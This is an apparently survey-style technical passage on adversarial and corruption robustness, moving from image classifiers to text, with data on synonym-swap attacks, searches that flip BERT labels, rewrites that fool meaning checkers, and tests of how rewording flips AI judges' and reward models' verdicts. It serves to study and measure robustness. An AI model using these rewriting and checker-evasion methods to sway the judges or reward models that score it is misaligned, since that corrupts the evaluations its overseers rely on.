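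Whether adversarial training appears to improve corruption robustness can depend on how the errors are averaged. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison and found that adversarial training raised mean corruption accuracy from 77% to 81%. They also computed Hendrycks and Dietterich's relative error, with the ordinary network in place of AlexNet as the reference. The adversarially trained network scored 108, worse than the 100 that the ordinary network scores by definition. The ordinary network made few errors on fog and brightness, so a moderate rise in errors there more than doubled the relative error on those corruptions and outweighed the improvements on noise.

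On the full ImageNet, adversarially trained networks also had lower plain accuracy on corrupted images. Rusak and colleagues tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C and found 29.1% accuracy, against 39.2% for the ordinary network. A larger adversarially trained network scored 35.0%, against 45.0% for its ordinary counterpart. Ford and colleagues could not have seen this, because they had no adversarially trained ImageNet network to test.

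Much of that ten-point loss came from a drop in accuracy that also appeared on clean images, where the adversarially trained ResNet-50 was about 15 points worse. It kept about 48% of its clean accuracy on ImageNet-C, while the ordinary network kept about 52%. If it had kept 52% too, its ImageNet-C score would still have fallen by about eight points. So adversarial training at this strength mainly made the classifier less accurate overall, and only slightly reduced the share of its clean accuracy that it kept on corrupted images.

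### Which corruptions gain

Yin and colleagues examined how fog and loss of contrast differ from noise and blur. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns vary slowly and carry the broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency patterns carry fine detail. Natural photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, and fog and loss of contrast mainly change those. Gaussian noise is spread evenly across all frequencies, so a larger share of its energy is at high frequencies than in a photograph. Many kinds of blur remove high frequencies.

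To test whether this matters, they added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 pictures, each the same total size. The ordinary network was sensitive to every frequency except the very lowest. Noise training and adversarial training both made the network far more tolerant of high frequencies but somewhat less tolerant of the lowest. When they added random noise limited to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network again did better, making less than half as many errors as the other two. Both methods had apparently trained the network to rely less on fine detail and more on broad structure, which helps when fine detail is damaged but hurts when the broad structure is.

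If that is right, removing the fine detail should have a similar effect. When Yin and colleagues filtered out the higher frequencies before images reached a network, its average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 83%, the same as with noise training and slightly above the 81% from adversarial training. But they argue that such a filter should not stop an attacker, because an ordinary network is easy to fool at nearly every frequency and the attacker can search among those the filter lets through. JPEG compression, which also discards fine detail, had already failed as a defence. A large part of the gain in corruption robustness from adversarial training can therefore come from a mechanism that offers no worst-case protection.

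Adversarial training also changed the attacks that gradient search found. The perturbations were spread across the frequencies for the ordinary network but concentrated at low frequencies for the adversarially trained one, which was still weak there.

The frequency account predicts less well for low-frequency corruptions. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, its accuracy fell from 96% to 91% on the mildest fog and from 74% to 46% on the most severe. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail but needs the low frequencies, which hold most of the information in a photograph. More varied training worked better with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of picture transformations that its designers had tuned for clean accuracy. It reached 86% on CIFAR-10-C and 95% on both fog and contrast, even without its own contrast and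 brightness operations.

Besides frequency, proposed explanations of corruption robustness include a preference for texture over shape and the thickness of the decision boundary. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) notes that large-scale evaluations have contradicted several explanations based on biases of this kind. The frequency account is best read as a good description of what noise training and adversarial training do, though it is known to fail for fog noise.

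### The size of the training budget

*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) explained part of the disagreement between these results. Earlier researchers had mostly tested existing adversarially trained networks, whose developers had chosen the perturbation budget to resist attacks. Kireev and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a range of budgets and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10-C.

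| Training budget per pixel value | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 74.5% |
| 1/255 | 82.7% |
| 8/255 (usual) | 73.8% |

So a little adversarial training helps a good deal, and the usual amount slightly hurts. Larger budgets cost clean accuracy, which fell only from 95.1% to 93.3% at 1/255, and beyond some point this loss outweighs the added resistance to damage. A researcher who compared only the first and last rows would find no benefit. (The exact figures depend on the network. The adversarially trained model that Ford and colleagues tested was larger and gained on the same benchmark.)

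Training with small budgets helps even though the corruptions change a picture much more than the training does. When Kireev and colleagues limited the total length of the change instead, the best budget was 0.1, while typical corruptions were about ten times as long. Training on tiny worst-case changes can therefore help a network tolerate large random ones, but its robustness to worst-case changes doesn't extend much beyond the training budget.

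Noise training can be less effective than it looks because it minimises the average loss over noisy copies of a picture. Gaussian noise of a given strength nearly always has about the same length, so these copies lie close to the surface of a sphere around the picture, and a low average loss there doesn't guarantee a low loss inside the sphere. Kireev and colleagues trained a network only on noisy pictures at σ = 0.05 and found that its loss was lowest at about that strength and higher for both stronger and weaker noise. Adversarial training did not have this problem, because it minimises the highest loss anywhere in the ball. Using clean pictures for half of each batch also solved the problem, and raised the accuracy of noise training on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%. That is better than any plain adversarial training achieved, although the comparison favours noise training because the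 test corruptions include noise.

Adversarial training with a small budget does not always help much against corruptions. On ImageNet-100, a subset with 100 classes and full-sized photographs, the best choice of budget raised corruption accuracy only from 47.5% to 47.7%, or to 48.4% with the limit on total length. Augmentation methods reached as much as 59.3%. On CIFAR-10, every method in the basic comparison, including noise training and adversarial training, reduced accuracy on fog and contrast. The corruption-robust network with 0.16% accuracy under attack in the comparison by Li and colleagues came from this same line of work. The amount of adversarial training that was best for corruptions gave almost no protection at the usual attack budget.

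Earlier work showed that adversarial training can also make a network more vulnerable to changes in spurious correlations, where a feature goes with a label in the training data but not in later use. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) identifies exceptions at smaller perturbation budgets.

### Why the correlations disagree

The correlation between corruption robustness and adversarial robustness depends on which models a researcher collects, because one first rises and then falls as the other increases. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured both for 326 publicly available ImageNet models. They scored corruption robustness as the share of clean accuracy that a model keeps on ImageNet-C, and adversarial robustness as the share it keeps under two gradient attacks. They found no significant correlation between the rankings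 (p = 0.84). But with a smaller set of models like those in a previous study, they reproduced that study's positive correlation, at 0.65.

The correlation also depended on the type of network. Among transformers, a newer design that processes a picture as a series of patches, models with higher corruption robustness tended to have higher adversarial robustness. Among convolutional networks, the older design, the correlation was negative for models trained on the standard ImageNet collection of 1,000 classes, but not for those trained on a larger version with about 21,000. A single coefficient for all 326 models does not show these differences.

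A more basic problem is that almost all of these models fail the adversarial test. The mean score in the collection under AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks, was 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.03. A rank correlation counts the difference between keeping 2% and 5% of accuracy as a real difference in robustness, and here it mostly compares models that an attacker can easily defeat. Even a strong positive correlation would not have meant that the models with good corruption scores were safe.

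Weaker attacks can also make it look as if there is a trade-off between the two kinds of robustness when there isn't. Hesse and colleagues looked at three recipes for longer and more careful ordinary training, called A1, A2 and A3. Measured with the two simpler attacks, adversarial robustness appeared to rise from 0.12 to between 0.32 and 0.47, while corruption robustness fell from 0.50 to about 0.05. Under AutoAttack, the same models scored only 0.05 for adversarial robustness, compared with 0.03 for ordinary training. A larger budget can't fully explain the lower scores, because adversarially trained models scored higher under AutoAttack than under the simpler attacks. Most of the apparent gain arose because the simpler attacks failed to find existing errors.

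Direct comparisons avoid some of these problems. Hesse and colleagues compared 11 pairs of otherwise similar models and found that adversarial training raised adversarial robustness from 0.12 to 0.52 and lowered clean accuracy from 82% to 74%. Corruption robustness fell from 0.66 to 0.62, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the ResNet-50 results of Rusak and colleagues, the share of clean accuracy kept on ImageNet-C also fell by about four points.

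Li and colleagues studied 706 models, nearly all adversarially trained. Accuracy on clean pictures predicted accuracy on corrupted ones well, and robustness to attacks on clean pictures predicted robustness to attacks on corrupted ones. On CIFAR-10 they found no clear correlation between accuracy and robustness to attacks, and on ImageNet they found a weak one. So "weakly correlated" is a fair description of large collections of models, but it is a poor guide to what happens when a developer trains a particular model. Adversarial training greatly improves robustness to noise, while training on noise has little effect on robustness to attacks.

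### Large pretrained models and the current benchmarks

Most of the networks in the early experiments were small by present standards and were trained on a single labelled dataset. Models trained on far more data are more robust to corruptions, but they are still not resistant to attacks. Hesse and colleagues compared 16 pairs of transformers and found that training on the larger ImageNet dataset raised corruption robustness from 0.69 to 0.75 but lowered adversarial robustness from 0.21 to 0.17. Under AutoAttack, adversarial robustness fell from 0.09 to 0.05.

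In self-supervised pretraining, a model first learns from pictures without labels. When full training on ImageNet followed, this pretraining raised adversarial robustness from 0.16 to 0.24, but the score under AutoAttack stayed at 0.07. Corruption robustness rose from 0.67 to 0.73, which was not a significant change. Hesse and colleagues ranked EVA02-B/14, a transformer with this kind of pretraining, first overall. It was right on 88% of clean pictures and kept 81% of that accuracy under corruption, but only 21% under the two simpler attacks.

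Vision-language models learn from pictures paired with text and can label a picture by comparing it with the names of the classes. They are known for robustness mainly because of how they handle unusual kinds of picture, such as sketches and artworks. On these, the 24 vision-language models in the study kept almost all their accuracy, while similar ordinary models kept 56% of theirs. The vision-language models had no such advantage on corrupted pictures, scoring 0.60 against 0.62, and did worse under adversarial attack, scoring 0.10 against 0.18.

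Chatbots that accept pictures are also vulnerable to adversarial attacks. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) used projected gradient descent to alter the pictures in a question-answering test, which lowered the accuracy of two openly available models, LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision. LLaVA scored higher on the unaltered pictures but lost more accuracy under attack, especially when larger changes were allowed, so accuracy on the ordinary test did not predict which model would be more robust.

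Adversarial training remains the main source of measured progress. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack at fixed budgets. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on it at a budget of 8/255, all published between 2018 and 2024, and 30 ImageNet models at 4/255. The best CIFAR-10 model that Li and colleagues tested in 2023 was right on 93.3% of clean pictures and 70.8% of attacked ones. *Auto-ART* (2026) chose models for its own tests from a March 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard, and several of them scored between 63% and 66%.

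The high scores need large networks and extra training pictures, real or generated. Medium-sized networks score lower. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports results for another defence, added to three versions of adversarial training on WideResNet-34-10. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 84% to 86% on clean pictures and 48% to 50% under AutoAttack. The scores under attack are large improvements on the near-zero scores of ordinary networks, but they were measured on pictures 32 pixels wide, with ten classes and changes of at most eight brightness steps.

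Li and colleagues tested adversarially trained models by attacking pictures that were already corrupted or came from a different collection. Their best CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under attack fell from 70.8% on clean pictures to 44.5% on the altered ones. The average fall across all their CIFAR-10 models was 18 percentage points, and it was 30 or more on fog and contrast. Extending the trend across models, they estimated that even a model with perfect adversarial robustness on clean CIFAR-10 pictures would reach only about 66% on the altered ones. Adversarial training had taught the networks to resist worst-case changes to the kind of picture they had trained on, and they lost much of that resistance when the starting picture was different.

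## How rewriting a text differs from perturbing an image

The image results rely on two facts that don't hold for text. Each pixel value can change slightly on its own, and a small enough change never alters the correct label. Rare flips in a model's output are as easy to miss with text as with images, but the geometry applies only partly to text, and the worst case is much harder to define and measure.

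### A finite but enormous set

An attacker can change every pixel value in an image by half a percent and let the effects add up. Text has no equivalent small change, because a writer either replaces "ocean" with "sea" or leaves it alone. An attacker who can see the model's gradient may use it to pick promising words, but a small step along the gradient usually ends at a point that doesn't correspond to any word.

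The permitted rewrites therefore form a list. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, give its length for synonym swaps. If a text has *W* replaceable words and each has *T* alternatives, the number of changed versions is

$$(T+1)^W-1.$$

If a text has 20 replaceable words and 5 alternatives for each, it has 6²⁰, or about 3.7 quadrillion, possible versions. Suppose one version in a million changes an AI judge's verdict. A tester who draws versions at random would need about a million draws to expect one changed verdict, even though about 3.7 billion versions would change it.

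A search needs far fewer tries, because it can build a harmful rewrite one word at a time. One method first ranks the words by how much the classifier's confidence drops when a placeholder replaces each one. It then goes down the ranking, tries every alternative for each word and keeps the most harmful. For 20 words with 5 alternatives each, this takes at most about 120 queries. The method needs a confidence score, and a judge that returns only a label gives a search less information.

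Yoo and colleagues compared several searches on BERT, a 2018 language model they used to label Yelp reviews as positive or negative. They ran each search with three sources of replacement words: words with similar vectors in a learned representation, HowNet (a database of words that share components of meaning) and WordNet (a kind of thesaurus). The table gives the share of reviews whose label each search changed, with the average number of queries in brackets.

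| Search | Similar vectors | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 29.9% (61) | 72.3% (279) | 53.9% (118) |
| Words ranked by importance | 33.2% (187) | 92.3% (344) | 55.3% (232) |
| Best single swap each time | 39.5% (810) | 93.2% (3,668) | 63.2% (1,480) |
| Particle swarm (many candidates at once) | 47.2% (20,279) | 96.6% (62,346) | 74.9% (28,971) |

Switching the search method from ranked words to the particle swarm took more than 100 times as many queries and raised the attack's success rate by 4 to 20 percentage points. Switching the permitted substitutes from words with similar vectors to words matched by HowNet raised it by more than 40 points with every search method. The definition of a permitted rewrite affected success more than the search method did, and a looser definition always makes an attack look stronger.

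### Distance is a poor stand-in for sameness

In the image test, ε limits how much an attacker can change an image and ensures that the correct label stays the same. No distance between texts does both. A limit of one changed word would allow an attacker to insert "not", which reverses a sentence's meaning, but would exclude a full paraphrase, which can replace nearly every word and keep the meaning.

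Researchers have tried to measure distance in meaning instead. A sentence encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, and the similarity of two lists, with a maximum of 1, is used to estimate how similar the texts are in meaning. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) shows that this estimate can be high even when the meaning has changed. One standard encoder gave "Two men are sitting down" and "Two women are standing down" a similarity of 0.93. Published attacks had accepted any rewrite that scored above 0.8, and in some cases above 0.5. The problem is worse for long texts, because a single changed word has less effect on the overall score, so adding "not" to an answer of several paragraphs might barely lower it.

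So a tester cannot define the adversarial test for a judge as "every text within ε", and has to specify the set 𝒯 in some other way. One option is a dictionary of allowed word swaps, which certified defences against word substitution also need. Another is the set of rewrites that a model produces and a checker approves. The worst-case result holds only for the chosen set, so two testers with different dictionaries can get very different results for the same judge, as the Yelp figures suggest.

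Any combination of pixel changes still gives a picture, but a changed text must meet further constraints to be valid. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues draw this contrast in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022), where TextFooler is their main example of a realistic text attack. An earlier study asked people whether TextFooler's rewrites preserved the original meaning, and their answers suggested that many did not.

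### How many rewrites keep their meaning

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined TextFooler and GeneticAttack, two attacks that swap words for synonyms until a classifier changes its label. Human raters scored how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers wanted an average of at least 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. According to a grammar checker, 50% of TextFooler's rewrites and 32% of GeneticAttack's had more errors than the original text.

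One TextFooler rewrite changed the description of a film from a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its label from positive to negative, which was reasonable because the new description is negative.

Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its limits. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of at least 0.98 between the original and altered sentences, and rejected any swap that added a grammatical error. They used human ratings to help choose the two similarity limits. They attacked BERT classifiers for three sets of reviews and for SNLI and MNLI, which test whether one sentence follows from another.

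| Dataset | Meaning rating, original limits | Meaning rating, strict limits | Attack success, original limits | Attack success, strict limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

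Most of the original success therefore depended on rewrites that the strict limits exclude. A poor search doesn't explain the low success rates under those limits, because on the short film reviews, a genetic algorithm with about 160 times as many queries raised success only from 10.6% to 12.0%.

But the strict figures aren't worst-case rates for meaning-preserving rewrites in general. Requiring a sentence similarity of 0.98 must also exclude many good paraphrases, and both attacks only swap single words. Morris and colleagues leave open how BERT would perform on full paraphrases that keep the meaning. The surviving edits that flip a label can also be very small. Changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" turned a negative label positive.

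*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applied 14 attack methods to five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. Five annotators then labelled each altered text afresh, and the researchers kept it only if at least four of them chose the original label.

They report in their summary that around 90% of the attacks' output was invalid, which overstates the problem. An automatic filter had removed 60–80% of the texts before any annotator saw them, either because they failed to fool other models or because they changed too many words. A text can fail both tests and still keep its meaning. Of the remaining texts, 30–40% were dropped because the annotators disagreed and 20–30% because they agreed on a different label, so between 30% and 50% of the texts that people examined were kept.

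Deliberate misspellings, such as "hu ge" for "huge", held up best under this checking. They are probably the closest equivalent in text to faint noise in an image, since readers overlook them.

Even after the checks, the benchmark was hard for the models of the time. DeBERTa, the best of those tested, averaged 92.7 on the ordinary tasks and 60.9 on the altered ones. The researchers had selected the machine-made texts because they fooled three other models, so the drop doesn't measure how often a rewrite causes an error. It does show that models made many errors even on texts whose labels people had confirmed.

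### Rewrites that fool the checker

A search may try thousands of candidate rewrites, too many to ask five people about each one. Testers instead use a second model to check whether each rewrite keeps the original meaning, but that model also makes mistakes. Morris calls a rewrite that changes the meaning but still passes this check a second-order adversarial example. A first-order example keeps the original meaning and fools the classifier.

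The sentence about the two men is a second-order example. The classifier's task was to determine whether that sentence followed from "Two bearded men sit side by side." When the rewrite changed the men to standing women, the classifier correctly changed its answer from entailment to contradiction. The rewrite had passed the checker, so an automatic test would have counted this correct answer as a failure.

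To test how easily this happens, Morris attacked two checkers directly. The attack replaced at least three words with their antonyms and succeeded if the checker still rated the texts as similar. Ordinary attacks on classifiers, run with the same checkers and thresholds, succeeded more than twice as often. The lower rate for the direct attack is mildly reassuring, but the two rates come from separate searches, so they don't show what share of the flips in an ordinary attack are spurious. The checkers also did badly on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning. They scored 0.61 and 0.66 at separating paraphrases from the other pairs, where guessing gives 0.5.

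Testers of AI judges now usually have a language model check the rewrites, as Dev and colleagues did, and it should be much better at this than these older encoders. But even a good checker's errors matter when testers look only at the rewrites that flip the verdict. Suppose the checker approves 10,000 rewrites, but 500 of them change the meaning, and 250 of those should get a different verdict. A judge that handles all 500 correctly produces 250 flips. If it also errs on 1% of the 9,500 valid rewrites, that adds 95 more. The judge is then right in 72% of the flips, even though 95% of the rewrites are valid.

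A tester who checks a random sample of the rewrites would find 95% valid and might trust the result. But an optimized search keeps only rewrites that flip the verdict, and the invalid ones are concentrated among those. People therefore need to check the rewrites that flipped the verdict. Image testers don't have this problem, because a program can check exactly whether a perturbed image is within ε of the original.

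### When wording should affect the verdict

Rewriting a text can change the correct verdict even when it preserves the meaning. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that sorts passages into modern and early modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label. Likewise, if an AI judge is told to choose the more concise of two answers, making one answer longer by paraphrasing it should count against that answer.

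Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, separate three definitions of an error on a changed input, which researchers often treat as one:

| The verdict on the changed input differs from | What this shows |
|---|---|
| the model's verdict on the original | the verdict is unstable |
| the right verdict for the original | the verdict is wrong if the change left the right verdict alone |
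| the right verdict for the changed input | the verdict is wrong |

The definitions agree when the model was initially right and the change doesn't alter the correct verdict. For images, a small ε ensures the second condition. The flip rate and the worst-of-*k* flip rate use the definition in the top row, so when the question is about style, they count some correct changes of verdict as failures.

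Adversarial GLUE had annotators label each altered text from scratch. This establishes the right verdict for the changed input, whereas asking people whether the meaning has survived, as in the TextFooler study, does not. Relabelling is harder when testing AI judges, because people often disagree about which answer is better. In the comparison by Zheng and colleagues, two people agreed only about four times in five, so if a person prefers a different answer after a rewrite, the change may be ordinary disagreement. A tester can avoid much of this problem by choosing criteria that wording should not affect, such as whether a calculation is correct.

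### Errors within a few edits

The theorem about Gaussian noise has a counterpart for text. Suppose a program fills each of a text's *n* positions independently at random from that position's own list of alternatives, and the distance between two versions is the number of positions in which they differ. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, prove that if a classifier, such as an AI judge, errs on a fixed share μ of such inputs, most inputs can be turned into ones it gets wrong by changing at most on the order of √*n* positions.

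McDiarmid's inequality, one of the tools in their paper, gives an explicit bound. Let *f* be the number of edits from a version to the nearest error. Changing one word changes *f* by at most 1, so the chance that *f* falls *b* or more below its mean is at most exp(−2*b*²/*n*). The same bound applies to the chance that *f* rises *b* or more above its mean.

Call the mean *a*. The errors themselves have *f* = 0, which is *a* below the mean, so μ can be at most exp(−2*a*²/*n*). Rearranging gives

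$$a\le\sqrt{\tfrac n2\ln\tfrac1\mu}.$$

Half of all versions lie at or above the median, so the limit on high values keeps the median within √((*n*/2) ln 2) of the mean. Adding the two distances gives

$$\text{median edits to an error}\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac n2}\left(\sqrt{\ln\tfrac1\mu}+\sqrt{\ln 2}\right).$$

When each position has two equally likely options, Diochnos and colleagues get a sharper result by using the exact shape that keeps errors farthest away. At an error rate of μ = 1%, which the table uses throughout, the result is about 1.17√*n* edits when *n* is large. They prove 1.52√*n* for every *n*.

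| Word choices, *n* | Places where two random two-option versions differ | General bound on edits to an error | Approximate two-option bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| 40 | 20 | 13 | 7 |
| 400 | 200 | 42 | 23 |
| 4,000 | 2,000 | 133 | 74 |

The general bound is informative for a text with 400 choices, because the error it guarantees is within 42 edits, far fewer than the 200 that separate two random versions. It is nearly uninformative for a text with 20 choices, because any other random version is about as close as the guaranteed error.

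Random versions of a short text differ in only a few times as many places as the sharper bound allows, because a short text offers few choices and not because words are discrete. With two options at each of *n* positions, the factor is about √*n*/2.34. It is almost the same, √*n*/2.33, for noise around a picture when the classifier's boundary is flat. *n* is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 picture and perhaps 40 for a short answer, so the factor falls from 24 to about 3.

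Suppose each of 20 words in a text has two forms, one that adds a point to a judge's score and one that subtracts a point, and the verdict flips when the total reaches 10. Choosing the forms at random gives a total of 10 or more about 2% of the time. Starting from a typical version with a total of zero, five well-chosen swaps are enough to flip the verdict.

The bound depends on assumptions that real rewriting often breaks. It assumes that word choices are independent, but each choice affects which other words fit nearby. It also assumes that every combination of choices keeps the meaning, but twenty near-synonyms that are each acceptable alone can together change the claim. Finally, it applies to a randomly chosen version of the text. The version someone wrote may be unusually far from any error, just as a clean image can be far from errors even when most of its noisy copies are close to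 them.

*Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) extends the result from independent choices to sequences in which each choice depends on the earlier ones. The attacker again overrides a number of choices proportional to √*n* for a fixed error rate, and the process continues normally after each override. This resembles a language model rewriting a text word by word while an attacker occasionally chooses the next word. But each word the attacker chooses can change everything after it, so the finished text may differ from the original in far more places than the attacker changed directly.

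The bound matters less for judges than for image classifiers for a more basic reason. Noise moves an image much farther than the perturbation budget allows, so a geometric argument is needed to connect an error in noise with a failure of the adversarial test. For judges, random and optimized rewrites can come from the same set, in which every rewrite is permitted however many words it changes. If one random rewrite flips the verdict, and the flip is valid and not just noise, the judge has already failed the worst-case test on that item. The number of edits matters only to an attacker who also wants the text to look untouched.

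The result about searching is still useful. Etesami and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the nearby errors. It goes through the positions in order, and at each one it fills in the remaining positions at random many times to estimate how likely the text is to end up as an error. It replaces a word when doing so raises that likelihood by a large enough factor. The running time is polynomial in *n* and 1/μ, whereas a tester who fixes all the queries in advance can need exponentially many to find an error that close. Very rare errors still take the algorithm a long time to find, because 1/μ is then huge. The theorem also doesn't rule out a robust classifier for the texts or pictures people actually produce.

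### Whether fluent rewriting keeps a judge on familiar ground

Many image attacks produce pictures that no camera would take. Perhaps a classifier fails on them because they are unlike anything in its training data. If so, attacks restricted to natural inputs should do much less harm. This is hard to test on photographs because nobody can say exactly which pictures are natural. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, tested it on drawings of curves, where the task is to say whether a curve crosses itself. A program generates each curve from a set of parameters and computes the correct label. The pictures it can produce form the data manifold, the surface on which natural pictures lie within the space of all pictures.

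They trained a network on 66 million of these drawings, each 60 by 60 pixels. One search could alter pixels freely, with a total change of length 0.15, which is hard to see. The other could alter only the curve's parameters, so it always produced another drawing of the same kind, and the program recomputed the right label after each change.

| Training | Search | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 98.75% |
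| Ordinary | Over pixels | 12.86% |
| Ordinary | Over curve parameters, at the most harmful size | 94.8% |
| With Gaussian noise | Over pixels | 92.84% |

Restricting the search to the manifold removed more than 90% of the errors. Training with noise, which in effect thickens the manifold until it includes the attacked pictures, removed about as many. The remaining errors tended to be on drawings where a small change to the curve would change the correct label, and people also found many of these drawings ambiguous.

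The search over curve parameters had little success, more likely because the network had seen enough drawings to learn the task well almost everywhere on the manifold than because there were fewer directions to search. A drawing depends on 100 points with two coordinates each, so the manifold has at most 200 dimensions out of 3,600. By the formula Fawzi and colleagues derived for random restrictions, that should put the nearest error only about four times farther away. But the search had little success at any of the nine sizes Kindermans and Staats tried, the largest of which was 256 times the smallest.

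Requiring rewrites to be fluent seems to restrict the search in a similar way. A language model's paraphrases are ordinary prose, which is abundant in the judge's training data, and they mostly exclude garbled strings and invented words. One would therefore expect a search over paraphrases to do less damage than a search over arbitrary strings.

In a test by Morris and colleagues, requiring correct grammar gave classifiers very little extra protection once rewrites had to keep their meaning. Removing the grammar check from their strict attack raised its success rate by less than two percentage points on every dataset, whereas removing the limit on word similarity raised it to between 53% and 87%. Grammar is only one part of fluency, but the test gives no evidence that ungrammatical text caused most of the errors.

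Adversarial GLUE includes both machine-made word changes and examples that people wrote. DeBERTa was right on 63% to 75% of the texts with altered words, depending on the kind of alteration, but on 23% to 54% of the human-written examples. Many of the human-written examples are new problems designed to be difficult, which explains part of the gap. Still, most of them are fluent, and the models did no better on them.

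The curve experiment also had exact labels and almost unlimited training data, which a judge lacks. When Kindermans and Staats trained on about 33,000 drawings instead of 66 million, accuracy on clean drawings fell to 89%. They expect noise training to help less on natural photographs, as earlier experiments had found. Defences that used a generative model to move pictures back onto the manifold had also failed, which Kindermans and Staats attribute to the difficulty of learning the manifold accurately.

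An AI judge is trained on an enormous amount of prose, but far less of it comes with reliable labels for which of two answers is better. Fluent rewrites resemble that prose, but the judge may still not have learned to evaluate them correctly.

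## How judges respond to rewrites made without consulting them

Rewording an AI judge's input without consulting the judge changes from about 1% to more than 40% of its verdicts, depending on the judge, the kind of rewrite and how vague the question is. The rewrite doesn't cause all of these changes, because many judges also give different verdicts on identical text. Newer and larger judges mostly do better, as larger image models did on corruptions, but the evidence for this is weaker for reworded instructions than for typos.

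### Running the test

A corruption test for a judge has four steps. First, the tester makes the rewrites with a fixed rule or a language model. Second, the tester checks that the rewrites keep the meaning. Third, the judge scores the originals and the rewrites, and the tester counts the changed verdicts. Fourth, the judge scores the originals again, so that the tester can subtract the changes that happen without a rewrite. Most of the tests below skip or weaken at least one step, which affects how their results can be interpreted.

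The checks on meaning vary most. For back-translation and some other rewrites, Wu and colleagues required a sentence similarity of only 0.7. Earlier attacks required 0.8, and even that let through changes in meaning. Weng and colleagues had three people compare each reworded safety policy with the original on six points, such as scope and exceptions. They accepted a rewrite only if all three people found all six points unchanged. About 97% of the rewrites passed the first time, and the researchers regenerated the rest until they passed.

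Even a faithful rewrite can be the wrong test for a particular judge. Ludwick and Hsiao therefore check separately whether the kind of rewrite suits the judge's criterion, whether the new text is a rewrite of that kind, and whether the expected result holds for that text.

### The noise floor

Unlike image classifiers, many judges sometimes give different verdicts on identical inputs, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four judges ten times on identical inputs through Google's cloud service. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%. The highest rate for any judge was 9.7%.

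Ayyagari did not isolate the cause. One likely source is rounding. A server processes many users' requests together, and the order in which it adds numbers can change the last digits of the result. In some models, other users' requests can also affect which parts of the network handle a given input. But in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four small open models gave the same verdicts when given the same 100 pairs of answers a second time. Swapping the order of the answers in each pair changed between 19 and 47 of the 100 verdicts.

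The noise falls mainly on close calls. Gemini 2.5 Pro's flips on Arena-Hard came from about an eighth of the comparisons, and its flip rate on those was about 40%. If the same amount of noise had been spread evenly, ten runs would have produced flips on at least a fifth of the comparisons. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) lists flip rates for GPT-4o-mini ranging from 0% on some questions to 46% on others. A worst-of-*k* baseline therefore grows more slowly with *k* than it would if every item were equally noisy.

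The excess flip rate is the ordinary flip rate minus the noise floor. *JudgeSense* explains that this measure can make a very noisy judge look insensitive to wording, because frequent changes on repetition leave little agreement for a rewrite to reduce. One DeepSeek V4 Flash judge, asked to rate the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, gave the same rating 62.8% of the time after a rewording and 63.0% of the time after plain repetition. The two rates are almost equal, but more than a third of the ratings changed in each case. *JudgeSense* therefore draws no conclusion about wording from any result where agreement on repetition is below 90%.

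### Reward models on reWordBench

Wu and colleagues applied 28 transformations to RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. They tested ten of the highest-ranked reward models of December 2024. Seven return a score for each response, and three are language models that pick one of the two. None of the verdicts is randomly sampled, so noise should explain little of the change in them.

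The table shows how often three of the models preferred the better response before and after each transformation. Random guessing would give 50%. The rates before transformation differ because each transformation applies to a different part of the collection.

| Transformation | Skywork-Reward 8B | QRM 8B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase by a language model | 91% → 75% | 75% → 65% | 92% → 82% |
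| Neighbouring letters swapped in half of the words | 91% → 84% | 75% → 80% | 92% → 88% |
| Letters replaced by look-alikes from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 75% → 55% | 92% → 59% |
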